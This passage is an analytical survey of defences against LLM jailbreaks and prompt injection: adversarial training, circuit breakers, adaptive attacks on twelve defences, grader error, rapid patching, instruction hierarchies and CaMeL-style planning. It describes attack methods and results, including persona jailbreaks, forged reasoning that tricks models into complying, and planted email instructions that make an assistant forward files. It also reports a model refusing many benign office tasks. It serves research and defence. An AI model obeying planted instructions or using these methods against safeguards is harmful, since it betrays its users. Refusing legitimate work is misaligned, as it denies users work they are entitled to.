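*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) found that two newer models resisted well-known jailbreaks but remained vulnerable to another attack. Three jailbreaks that ask the model to play a fictional persona were tested on 100 harmful requests. They worked at least 95% of the time against Vicuna, an older open model, and at most 1% of the time against GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Plain requests worked more often on the newer models, 7% of the time on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude Sonnet 4. Luo and Han think that developers have trained recent models against these personas, so using one now seems to make a refusal more likely. But an attack that disguises the request as part of another task got answers to 98% of the requests from GPT-4o and 60% from Claude Sonnet 4. Luo and Han allowed this attack 36 tries per request and the personas only five, but plain requests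 with 36 tries still reached only 8% and 6%.

### Training against a live search

A developer who trains on a fixed list of attacks is always behind whoever writes the next one. Adversarial training tries to close this gap by running the attack during training. In outline, it chooses the model's parameters $\theta$ to solve

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{s\in S}\,L(\theta;x,s)\Big],$$

where $x$ is a harmful request, $s$ is text that the attacker adds, and the loss $L$ is high when the model complies. For each request, a program searches the set $S$ for the text that works best against the current model, and training then teaches the model to refuse it. As the model improves, the search has to find something new.

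HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests and attacks from 2024, came with R2D2, a model its makers had trained this way against the 2023 search for optimized strings. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) compared R2D2 with Mistral's own chat model of the same size. Optimized strings worked on 7.8% of requests to R2D2 and 88.7% of requests to the Mistral model. The formula covers only text from $S$, and R2D2's resistance to other attacks was uneven. Jailbreaks that people had written by hand worked on 14.2% of requests to R2D2 and 77.4% of requests to the Mistral model. PAIR, an attack in which another language model writes and revises readable prompts, still worked on 59.9% of requests to R2D2, compared with 69.5% for the Mistral model. R2D2 was also a worse assistant, scoring 6.0 out of 10 on a test of conversation where the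 Mistral model scored 7.6. The two models differ in other parts of their training, which may explain part of these gaps.

### Circuit breakers

Zou and colleagues wanted a defence that did not depend on a list of attacks. There are countless ways to ask for something harmful, but they reasoned that the model must pass through similar internal states whenever it writes the harmful answer. Their method, circuit breaking, disrupts those states.

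Training uses two collections of text, one of harmful answers and one of ordinary conversations. Let $h(x)$ be the original model's activations on a text $x$, and $h'(x)$ those of the model in training. For a harmful text $x_s$ and an ordinary text $x_r$, training minimizes

$$c_s\max\big(0,\cos(h(x_s),h'(x_s))\big)+c_r\,\lVert h(x_r)-h'(x_r)\rVert.$$

The first term falls to zero when the new activations on harmful text are at right angles to the old ones. The model then tends to lapse into nonsense after it starts a harmful answer. The second term keeps the activations on ordinary text unchanged. At the start of training all the weight is on the first term, and by the end the two weights are equal.

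Because circuit breakers act while the model is writing, they also address the weakness that refusals depend on an answer's first few tokens. When researchers supplied the opening of a harmful answer, Llama 3 8B completed it for 84.9% of requests, compared with 3.3% with circuit breakers. Across ten tests, the average attack success rate fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, and the model lost almost none of its ability. Cygnet, a more heavily modified version, averaged 0.8%.

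These were some of the best results that anyone had published for a trained defence, and other researchers soon tested them again.

| Defence and type of attack | First claim | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers, attacker adjusts the prompt's internal numbers | 9.6% | 100% (Schwinn, July 2024) |
| Cygnet, attacker sends text | 0% | 70.4% (Li and colleagues, August 2024) |
| Circuit breakers, attacker sends text | 0% to 7.5% | 100% (Nasr and colleagues, October 2025) |

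The first of these results came within about a month, when Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, made a few simple changes to an existing attack. Much like the adversarial pictures of 2023, the attack works on the numbers into which a model converts its prompt, so the attacker needs the weights. Schwinn acknowledged that the result might not carry over to ordinary users, but it showed that the original test, meant by Zou and colleagues as a stand-in for a worst-case attacker, was too weak.

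Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, tested text-only attacks written by people. They gave experienced red-teamers a chat window and 240 harmful requests from HarmBench. Up to three people worked on each request separately, with 30 minutes each and no limit on turns. Reviewers and then GPT-4o checked each claimed success. Against three open defences, the red-teamers' success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined. Successful attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average, and more than nine in ten needed several turns.

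One of these defences trained the model to refuse at any point in an answer, the most natural remedy to draw from the research on shallow refusals. Human red-teamers broke it too. They also had more success against Cygnet than against plain circuit breakers, although Cygnet had resisted automated attacks better. A developer choosing between those two on their automated scores would have picked the one that people found easier to break.

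Li and colleagues also tested a model that other researchers had trained to forget biology knowledge with dangerous uses. Over 240 hours of work, people recovered answers to many more of the 43 test questions than the automated attacks did, so the training had hidden at least some of the knowledge without removing it. Li and colleagues warn against treating any of these figures as a fair comparison between people and programs, since the people had more turns and cost far more.

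### Twelve defences and attackers who knew about them

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, a group with members at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published the most thorough test of this kind, *The Attacker Moves Second*. They attacked twelve published defences, adapting their methods to each one. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The table gives figures from the paper's main chart as described in Willison's (2025) blog series *Prompt injection*, with two corrections from the paper's text and detailed results.

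| Defence | How it works | Fixed or weak attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimized protective prompt | 0% | 98% |
| Circuit breakers | Disrupts internal states behind harmful answers | 8% | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to keep instructions and data apart | 62% | 100% |
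| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore planted instructions | 5% | 96% |
| Protect AI | Screens text with a small classifier | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Screens text with a small classifier | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a small classifier | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | Screens text with Google's commercial filter | 0% or 28% | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a text distracts a model from repeating a secret word | 0% | 80% |
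| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and looks for the same actions | 0% | 89% |

Most of the figures in the fixed-attack column come from the group's own runs, so they sometimes differ from what a defence's developers reported. MetaSecAlign's developers, for example, reported 2%. The chart and the detailed results give different figures for Model Armor. Data Sentinel's 80% measures how accurately the model did the attacker's task instead of the user's, and is about the same as with no defence.

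The group used four kinds of attacker. The first was the 2023 search for optimized strings, which they considered unreliable and applied only to RPO. The second was a language model trained by reinforcement learning. It had 32 separate sessions for each target, with five rounds per session to improve its text using the target's response and a score. Its weights were updated to favor whatever had worked. The third was an evolutionary search in which Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the most promising earlier attempts, up to a limit of 800 queries. The fourth was a group of more than 500 people who entered an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

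Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that none of this was a new idea. The attacks worked because the attackers targeted the specific defence and kept trying. MELON, for example, relied on the attacker not knowing how its second run differs from the first. An attacker who had read the MELON paper could write instructions that applied in only one run, and the attack success rate on one model rose to 95%.

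The number of queries the search needed shows most clearly how little some defences added. The table below covers AgentDojo, a simulated office in which an assistant handles messages, files and travel bookings. The last column gives the median number of queries for the cases in which the search succeeded.

| Model and defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Queries needed |
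|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no added defence | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| GPT-5 Mini, no added defence | 72% | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting | 76% | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |

Spotlighting made a typical attacker of Gemini use one more query. PIGuard added more queries than that, but it also stopped the assistant from doing nearly half of its ordinary work. GPT-5 Mini, with no added defence, withstood every fixed attack, so a developer who had run only those attacks would have reported a perfect score. The search still succeeded against it in three cases out of four.

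On GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting cut the search's success rate from 75% to 47%, which complicates the group's conclusion that protective prompts add no robustness. The difference could be partly luck, because the group ran the search only once per case and its results vary a lot between runs. The group expects that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini as well, but did not test this.

People did better than the programs. At least one contest entrant succeeded on each of the 29 cases that both attempted, while the search succeeded on 69%. The best single entrant who tried all 29 succeeded on 75%. Most submissions failed, and in one challenge only 0.2% or 0.3% succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with prompt sandwiching. If each attempt had an independent 0.2% chance, 500 attempts would produce at least one success 63% of the time, so a contest with hundreds of entrants can break a system even when nearly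 all of them fail.

The study has limits as evidence about safety training. Ten of the twelve defences target prompt injection, and only RPO and circuit breakers target jailbreaks. The attackers also received feedback that real attackers might not get, including the classifiers' confidence scores. Someone who plants instructions on a web page usually can't watch a stranger's assistant read it, though they can practise on their own account. The researchers also deliberately set no limit on the attackers' computing budget, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing it would take.

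### Models that reason about the rules

In December 2024 OpenAI described a different kind of safety training, called deliberative alignment, which teaches a model the rules directly instead of leaving it to infer them from good and bad answers. OpenAI had a model answer prompts that included the relevant written policy, reasoning about the policy before it answered. Another model graded the results against the policy. OpenAI then fine-tuned on the best results with the policy removed from the prompts, so that the model learned to recall the rules, and used reinforcement learning to reward answers that followed them. The company reported that its o1 models resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests.

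Reasoning before answering should help somewhat, because it lets a model decode a harmful request in an unusual format and compare it with the rule, when a model that has to answer at once may not recognize the harm. OpenAI researchers reported in early 2025 that many attacks on o1 models succeeded less often as the models spent more computation on reasoning, and in several tests they almost never succeeded. The researchers also found exceptions, including requests whose harmfulness was ambiguous and attacks that cut the reasoning short or wasted it. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so an attacker can try to mislead the reasoning too.

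Other results on whether reasoning helps are mixed. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, entrants attacked Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without its reasoning mode in five challenges that had no added defence. Reasoning lowered the share of successful submissions in two challenges, in one case from 28.8% to 10.7%, and raised it in the other three, in the most extreme case from 2.9% to 12.8%. These shares are rough because they depend on who entered which challenge. They also concern prompt injection, where the planted instruction may not break any rule that the model could recall.

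Cisco's May 2026 comparison of 15 closed models provides more evidence that reasoning helps models resist jailbreaks. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, turning on reasoning in xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks by more than 40 percentage points, or roughly half, but more than four in ten attacks still succeeded.

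### One message or a whole conversation

Cisco mainly wanted to know whether single-message tests predict how a model handles an attacker who keeps trying. Its researchers sent about 30,000 single prompts and held more than 1,400 conversations in which they rephrased refused requests, took on personas or broke a request into pieces.

| Model | Single message | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Low single digits | Nearly 25% |
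| Claude models | Low single digits | 11% to 16% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | About 18% | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | Not given | 88% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | Relatively high | About 8% |

GPT-5.4 and the Claude models scored similarly on the single-message test but rather differently on the conversation test. More than half of the 15 models had a gap of at least 15 points between the two tests.

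Cisco sells security products for AI systems, so it benefits if buyers conclude that a model's own training is not enough. All three Amazon models did better in conversation than on single messages, but an attacker who can send several messages can always stop after one. If both tests had used the same requests and attacks, the attack success rate over several turns could not be lower except by chance. Part of the gap, in either direction, must therefore come from differences in what Cisco asked and how. The ranking at the top is also uncertain, because there were fewer than 100 conversations per model on average, too few to separate 8% from 11% with any confidence. The difference between 18% and 73% is much too large to be explained by the small sample, and it agrees with what Li and colleagues found with human attackers two years earlier.

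### How reliable the graders are

Nearly all of these figures depend on a program that classifies answers as harmful or not. The six graders that Mu compared with human judgements in September 2026 measure different things. One checks whether the answer displays a particular harmful behaviour. Another counts any useful progress towards the request, even in an incomplete or fictional answer. A third scores how specific and convincing the answer is.

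The best of the six graders agreed with people on 92% of one set of answers and 95% of another. The grader from JailbreakBench, a popular benchmark, agreed on 85.5% of the second set. People judged only 73 of the 330 answers in that set to be successful jailbreaks. The grader's published scores imply that it marked about 85 as successful, of which 30 were wrong, and missed 18 real ones. Its overall success rate was still close, at 26% instead of 22%, because many of the errors cancelled out.

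They would not cancel for a very strong or a very weak defence. If $s$ is the true success rate, $r$ the share of real successes that the grader catches and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly counts, the measured rate is

$$m=sr+(1-s)f.$$

For this grader, $r$ is about 0.75 and $f$ about 0.12, so a true rate of 1% would appear as about 13%, and a true rate of 90% as about 69%. These errors shrink the measured gap between good and bad defences, so they cannot explain a jump from near zero to over 90%. They could easily account for a difference of a few points between two defences.

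Mu's second set leaves out refusals, so most of its cases are hard to grade. A grader would make fewer mistakes on a model that usually refuses outright. Each set also came from the makers of one of the graders, although the same grader did best on both. The study is therefore a reason to check which grader a paper used, but not to dismiss all graders.

An attacker optimizing against a grader can also exploit the grader's mistakes. In the tests on StruQ, the attacking model learned to raise its score by repeating a string until the target echoed it, which revealed nothing about the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked their successful attacks by hand.

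### The case for patching quickly

Patching seems to work better as ongoing maintenance than as a permanent fix. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) assume that any fixed defence will eventually fail, and ask how quickly a developer can recover after a new attack appears.

The researchers gave the defender one successful example of each of six jailbreak methods. A language model made about 1,000 attempts to write variants of each example, and the researchers used the results to fine-tune Llama Guard 2, Meta's prompt filter. The success rate fell by 99.6% for new attacks that used the same methods, and by 93.6% for altered versions, such as those with a different cipher. Across both tests, the average attack success rate was 12% when the filter trained only on repeated copies of the original examples, and about 1.3% when it trained on the full set of variants. The filter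 blocked few additional harmless prompts, though this was probably helped by some of its training data coming from the same collection of conversations as the test.

Peng and colleagues chose the altered attacks themselves, and nobody revised them after seeing the new filter, so their result covers only an attacker's first change of approach. PromptGuard and the other classifiers in the 2025 tests had also learned from known attacks, but they fared worse against an attacker who could make dozens of changes, watching the defence each time. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know about their method may find ways to exploit it.

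Patching quickly shortens the period of exposure. If a new working jailbreak appears every $T$ days and the developer takes $d$ days to notice and fix each one, the system is vulnerable for a fraction $d/T$ of the time. With one new jailbreak a month, a three-day response leaves it vulnerable 10% of the time and a three-week response 70%. These numbers are invented, but they show why noticing attacks can matter as much as stopping them. Patching is less effective against an attacker who keeps a jailbreak private and uses it sparingly, because the developer may not notice it for months.

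OpenAI has adopted this approach for its browser, ChatGPT Atlas. In an October 2025 statement quoted by Willison, the company's head of security, Dane Stuckey, listed rapid response first among its protections and called prompt injection an unsolved problem. Willison points out that a central service can watch all of its users for signs of a new attack, but that this doesn't protect the users whom the attack reaches first. Peng and colleagues accept that rapid response may be inadequate where a single answer can do serious damage, and expect it to work better where misuse takes a long series of exchanges.

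### Patches and structural defences

A patch stops the attacks that its developer has in mind and, if the training includes good variants of them, some similar attacks. A structural defence limits what the system can do once an attacker has fooled the model, so it prevents a class of consequences whatever the attack was.

Nasr and colleagues left out one family of structural defences, in which the assistant plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text. That order meant their attacks could not have changed what the assistant did in most of the test cases. Five of the group had helped create one of these defences, CaMeL. The group cautions that such designs suit a limited range of tasks and make the assistant noticeably less useful.

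Meta proposed a simpler rule in 2025, the Agents Rule of Two. Until someone can reliably detect prompt injection, an assistant working without supervision should have no more than two of three properties: it reads untrustworthy text, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside world. An assistant that reads strangers' emails and the user's files but can't send anything may still try to follow a planted instruction to forward those files, but it will fail. Willison considers the rule the best practical advice available but objected that an assistant without private data can still do damage if it reads hostile text and can change things. Meta then relabelled the permitted pairs on its diagram from "safe" to "lower risk".

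Both approaches work only when the harm is an action the system can block. When a user asks a chatbot for dangerous instructions, the answer itself is the harm, and the developer can prevent it only by recognizing the request or the answer in time.

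## 2023 to 2026: instructions hidden in data, and designs that assume the model can be fooled

Prompt injection tests safety fine-tuning differently from a jailbreak, because the user is honest and the attacker is whoever wrote the email, web page or calendar entry that the model reads for the user. The attacker usually wants the model to do something that the system around it could block, such as forwarding a file, making a payment or deleting a message.

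### An honest user and a hostile document

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarize the day's email, and one message contains an instruction for any assistant reading it to forward the user's invoices to an outside address. Forwarding invoices is an ordinary task, so training a model to refuse requests for weapons or malicious software doesn't teach it to refuse this one. To behave correctly, the model has to recognize that the instruction came from someone with no authority over the mailbox.

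In their survey of jailbreaks, Mia and colleagues count a prompt injection as a jailbreak only if it bypasses an explicit safety policy. They exclude injections that merely redirect a permitted task, as the invoice injection might. A model can therefore do very well on jailbreak tests and still forward the invoices.

Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, meaning that someone with less authority tricks it into misusing its own. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, used the term for what he considered the most dangerous form of prompt injection. Earlier that year, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic account of the attack in *Not What You've Signed Up For*. They called it indirect prompt injection because the attacker never types anything to the model, and they demonstrated it on real products,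 including the GPT-4 chat in Microsoft's Bing search engine. They listed possible consequences including data theft and messages that spread themselves from one assistant to the next.

Later cases involved assistants with more access. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) cites a 2025 demonstration in which an emailed invitation let attackers locate a person, extract data and switch on a boiler. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes EchoLeak, which affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, as the first "zero-click" data breach in a production language-model system, meaning that the victim did not have to click on anything. EchoLeak's severity score was 9.3 out of 10.

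### Training a model to rank its instructions

Developers first tried to teach the model whose instructions take priority. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI generated training examples for each level of a ranking that put the developer's instructions first, then the user's, then any in web pages or tool output. The model learned to follow lower-ranking instructions that were compatible with the higher ones, such as a user asking a shop's chatbot to reply in Spanish, and to answer as though conflicting ones were absent. For simplicity, the researchers treated every instruction in web pages and tool output as conflicting.

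Let $s$ be the developer's instructions, $u$ the user's request, $d$ a document and $i$ an instruction that someone has planted in it. The training aims for

$$\pi(\cdot\mid s,u,d+i)\;\approx\;\pi(\cdot\mid s,u,d),$$

so that the planted text makes no difference to the distribution of answers. This is a good definition of what a user wants. But, as with refusals, training enforces it only on the examples it covers.

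The researchers applied the method to GPT-3.5 and reported a 63% improvement in resistance to attacks that try to extract the developer's instructions. Resistance to jailbreaks rose by more than 30%, even though the training examples included none. The model also refused harmless requests somewhat more often.

OpenAI's later models have improved a great deal on the company's own tests. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports scores on two tests of resistance to known prompt injections, with higher scores being better. One test covers connectors, which link a model to services such as a user's email. The other covers web search and function calling, in which the model sends requests to outside software.

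| Model | Connectors | Search and function calling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.649 | 0.423 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.971 | 0.568 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.998 | 0.697 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.000 | Not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.000 | 0.910 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.000 | 0.946 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.999 | 0.897 |

If the score is the share of attacks that a model resists, successful attacks on search and function calling fell from about 58% with GPT-5.1 to 9% with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time. That is a substantial improvement, but scores depend heavily on the attacks used. According to OpenAI, the second test has much the same format as the first but uses stronger attacks. GPT-5.2 scored 0.971 on the first and 0.568 on the second, so the first column alone would have made the problem look nearly solved. A test set of strong attacks is also weak evidence of how often attacks in ordinary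 web pages would succeed.

Both tests use attacks that OpenAI already knew about. In August 2026 the company added a description of GPT-Red, a model it trains by self-play reinforcement learning to attack other models. In this training, the attacker improves by playing repeatedly against a defender. OpenAI finds GPT-Red particularly good at prompt injections that use human-like strategies. The company tests its GPT-5.6 models against GPT-Red in two settings. In one, a user tries to get around the developer's instructions. In the other, text from an outside tool is written to make the model do something the user did not ask for.

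This is a better test than a fixed list, because the attacker can invent methods that nobody wrote down. But GPT-Red controls only one message in each attack, and OpenAI measures its success rate by dividing the number of successes by the number of queries to the defender. That average could be very low even if a few attacks worked nearly every time.

### How a model tells who is speaking

A ranking of instructions helps only if the model can tell where each piece of text came from. The software around a chat model puts special markers around each piece to show whether it is the developer's instructions, the user's message, a tool's output, or the model's own reasoning or answer. An attacker who writes a web page controls the words but not the real markers. Ye and colleagues asked whether models use the markers or the words to identify a text's role.

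A model could resist a planted instruction in two ways. It might recognize that the text came from a tool and treat it as information, however the attacker phrased it. Or it might recognize a type of attack it saw in training, such as a request for a password file. Recognizing the source should work on new attacks, but recognizing the type of attack may not.

To separate the two, the researchers wrote text in the style of the target model's own reasoning and placed it in the user's message or in a web page. A model that relied on the markers would treat this text as coming from outside. On 313 harmful chat requests, six OpenAI models complied at most 4% of the time when the requests were plain or used standard jailbreaks. With the forged reasoning added, o4-mini and the two open-weight gpt-oss models complied with more than 80%, and the three GPT-5 models with between 17% and 52%. In another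 test, an assistant was asked to summarize a web page that contained an instruction to upload a secret file. Ordinary planted instructions worked 0% to 2% of the time, except on the smaller gpt-oss model, where they worked 26% of the time. With forged reasoning, they worked 56% to 70% of the time on every model.

The success of the forged text depended much more on its style than on the reasons it gave. Absurd reasons, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked 60% of the time, and plausible ones worked 63% of the time. When another model reworded the forgeries to remove the target model's characteristic phrasing but keep the argument, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

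Ye and colleagues then looked for the same confusion inside four open-weight models. They took ordinary web text and wrapped identical passages in the markers for each of the five roles. On these they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations $h_t$ at token $t$ and estimates, for example,

$$P(\text{user}\mid h_t),$$

the probability that the token is the user's. Because the words were identical in every role, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers. The researchers then ran it on real conversations. Text that people had written as users, but which now sat inside the markers for a tool's output, still scored between 76% and 88% as user text, and no more than 20% as tool output.

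The confusion also predicted which attacks would work. The team wrote 212 ways of introducing the same planted command, some of which claimed that it came from the user, and sampled 1,000 attempts. The success rate rose from 2% in the group where the command scored lowest on the probe's measure of similarity to user text to 70% in the group where it scored highest.

Their conclusion that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space" (the space of a model's activations) goes further than this evidence. The probe finds a direction that responds to both style and markers, but a model could also track the markers somewhere a simple probe misses. The probed models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters and did not include GPT-5.6. A more limited finding is well supported. An attacker can change the style of a text at will, style affects how the model treats that text, and changing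 the style alone moved the success rate by about 50 percentage points.

If models resist attacks mostly by recognizing familiar ones, making them more resistant may also make them more likely to refuse legitimate work. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports a possible example from tests of assistants on office tasks. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 tasks that contained no attack. Some of these refusals must have come from other configurations or not ended the task, because the model completed 69% of the same tasks when no defence was added. The researchers suspect that Fable 5 reacted to features of a well-known prompt injection benchmark, in which case real users might see fewer refusals.

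### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over

The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, an older attack on databases. A website might build a database command by joining its own text to whatever a visitor types into a search box. An attacker can then type something that the database reads as part of the command, causing it to delete or reveal records. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that he chose the name because assistants have the same flaw of joining trusted and untrusted text into one stream.

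Databases have a dependable remedy. The website sends the command first, with a gap where the visitor's text will go. The database works out the command's structure before filling the gap, so it treats whatever the visitor typed as a value to search for and never as a command.

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on computer security, published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. It argued that comparing the two attacks encourages people to wait for a remedy like the one for SQL injection, when there may never be one for prompt injection. A language model predicts the next token from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. The NCSC therefore advised organizations to assume that anyone might trick the model into misusing its access, to limit what it can do, and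 to avoid using one where they could not accept the remaining risk.

Experiments by Ye and colleagues support this account for the models they tested, but it remains a claim about current models, and some researchers are trying to encode each token's source in a model's internal representations. The NCSC's argument also covers only the model, not the software around it. A database is safe because it fixes the command before the visitor's text arrives, and the software around a model can do something similar by fixing the model's plan before untrusted text arrives.

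### From two models to CaMeL

Willison proposed such a design in April 2023. A privileged model takes the user's request and has access to the tools, while a quarantined model reads emails and web pages and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes data between them. To summarize an email, the controller follows commands from the privileged model. It fetches the email and stores it under a name such as VAR1, gets a summary of VAR1 from the quarantined model and stores it as VAR2, then shows VAR2 to the user. The privileged model sees only the names, so instructions hidden in the email can't reach it.

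The quarantined model may pass output directly to the privileged model only if the controller can verify it, such as a choice from a fixed list of categories. The privileged model can refer to any other output only by name, without seeing its contents. Willison himself called the design "pretty bad", because it made assistants harder to build and worse to use, and a single mistake that let the quarantined model's text reach the privileged model would undo the protection.

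It also had a flaw that he did not notice. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, pointed it out in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), the paper that introduced CaMeL. In their example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and the meeting notes contain both Bob's address and the document's name. An attacker who can write in the notes can't add a new action, but can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The assistant then carries out the steps the user wanted but sends the document to the wrong person.

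CaMeL deals with the same request as follows:

1. The planning model sees the user's request and a description of the tools. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: find the notes, extract the document's name, extract Bob's address, fetch the document, send it. It writes this before anything has opened the notes.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. When it fetches the notes, it labels them with their source and with the people who may read them.
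3. The quarantined model reads the notes and returns two values, a document name and an address. The program can require the second to have the form of an email address, so a paragraph of instructions would not fit. The interpreter labels both values as derived from the notes.
4. The interpreter fetches the document from the user's drive and labels it with its own source and permitted readers.
5. Before it sends anything, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that looks at the action, the values involved and their labels. The policy returns a decision to allow or deny the action, with a reason.

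Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the two labels, called Sources and Readers. A standard way to combine them when a program builds a value $v$ out of several others is

$$\text{Sources}(v)=\bigcup_j \text{Sources}(v_j),\qquad \text{Readers}(v)=\bigcap_j \text{Readers}(v_j).$$

A value made by combining others keeps all their sources, and only people who may read every part may read the whole. Suppose Ana, Bob and the user may read the document, but only Bob and the user may read the notes. Only Bob and the user may then read a message that quotes both. A policy could allow the assistant to send a message only to people who may read it, so this message could go to Bob but not to Ana or the attacker. In the version Willison describes, the policy instead checks whether the user already trusts the recipient, and asks the user to approve an unfamiliar address.

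The design assumes that the planted text fooled the quarantined model, so neither policy depends on whether it did. This design is much closer to Anderson's reference monitor than safety fine-tuning is, because every action goes through the interpreter, neither model can alter the policies, and people can read and test the code, though they still have to show that it is correct.

The meeting notes also show how CaMeL differs from simpler rules:

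| Design | What it enforces | What happens to Bob's document |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | The user confirms each step | Safe if the user checks the address each time |
| Rule of Two | No unsupervised assistant reads untrusted text, has private data and can act or communicate outside | The assistant needs supervision, because this task takes all three |
| Two models | The planner never sees untrusted text | The attacker can't add a step but can change the address |
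| CaMeL | The same, plus labels and a policy check on each action | The interpreter blocks an address that the policy doesn't permit |

Meta's Rule of Two is much easier to apply, because a developer only needs to list what the assistant can reach. But without human supervision, it rules out many tasks people want an assistant to do. CaMeL can permit these tasks because it judges each action separately. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) discusses a paper by 11 researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere that describes several more designs. All of them deliberately prevent an assistant from solving arbitrary tasks, which the researchers consider a worthwhile trade-off.

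### The price of planning first

Researchers disagree about how much CaMeL reduces an assistant's usefulness on AgentDojo's office tasks. Its developers wrote that it "effectively solves" the benchmark, and Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the loss of usefulness in those tests as comparatively modest. *SecureClaw* (2026), which introduces a competing system, reports a much larger loss. In its run of CaMeL's published code, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but the assistant completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw.

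The developers of a rival system have a reason to prefer a low figure, and they had to adapt CaMeL's code to run it. Small setup choices can also greatly affect the results. A normal assistant sees a tool's result before working out how to read it, but CaMeL's planner has to write the code for reading the result without seeing one. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that AgentDojo's tool descriptions do not specify the format of the results, and that they had to add this information to get reasonable performance, as CaMeL's developers had done.

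In their own tests on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks that several cooperating agents carry out, CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The reduction was smaller for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, averaging 13.4 points. Most failures came from committing to a plan too early. Sometimes a result showed that the task needed an extra step, but the program had no branch for it. At other times an agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for a close match instead, and the program continued without adjusting for the substitution.

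The drawbacks are greater still for assistants that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), a planner wrote a complete program before it saw the screen, with a branch for every situation it could foresee, such as a browser that was already open. Plans for AgentDojo averaged about five tool calls and four branches. Plans for computer use averaged 41 calls and 40 branches, and about half of each plan never ran. The best result retained 57% of a frontier model's performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, under generous scoring that counted a task as solved if any of several attempts worked.

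CaMeL may not be worth its drawbacks for the strongest models. Peters-Gill and colleagues attacked each of five models 949 times in a version of AgentDojo that divides the work among several agents. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL for each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
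| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On these figures GPT-5.5 gains nothing from CaMeL, but the attacks came from a benchmark and nobody adapted them to GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading its 0% as general robustness, and cite a large public competition in which adaptive attackers had some success against every frontier model tested. GPT-5.2's scores on OpenAI's two tests showed that a nearly perfect result can disappear quickly when the attacks improve. An assistant protected by CaMeL should withstand new attacks of the same kind, because no wording lets an email add a step to a program that already exists. If an assistant only drafts replies for the user to check, GPT-5.5's training may be enough, and CaMeL's added protection would not justify the lost tasks, but the measured rate is a weak basis for trusting an assistant that can make payments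 unsupervised.

The simpler explanation for Flash Lite's low figure is that it was the weakest of the five and completed only 28% of the ordinary tasks. A model that can't carry out its user's instructions will often fail to carry out an attacker's too.

### Attacks that leave the plan intact

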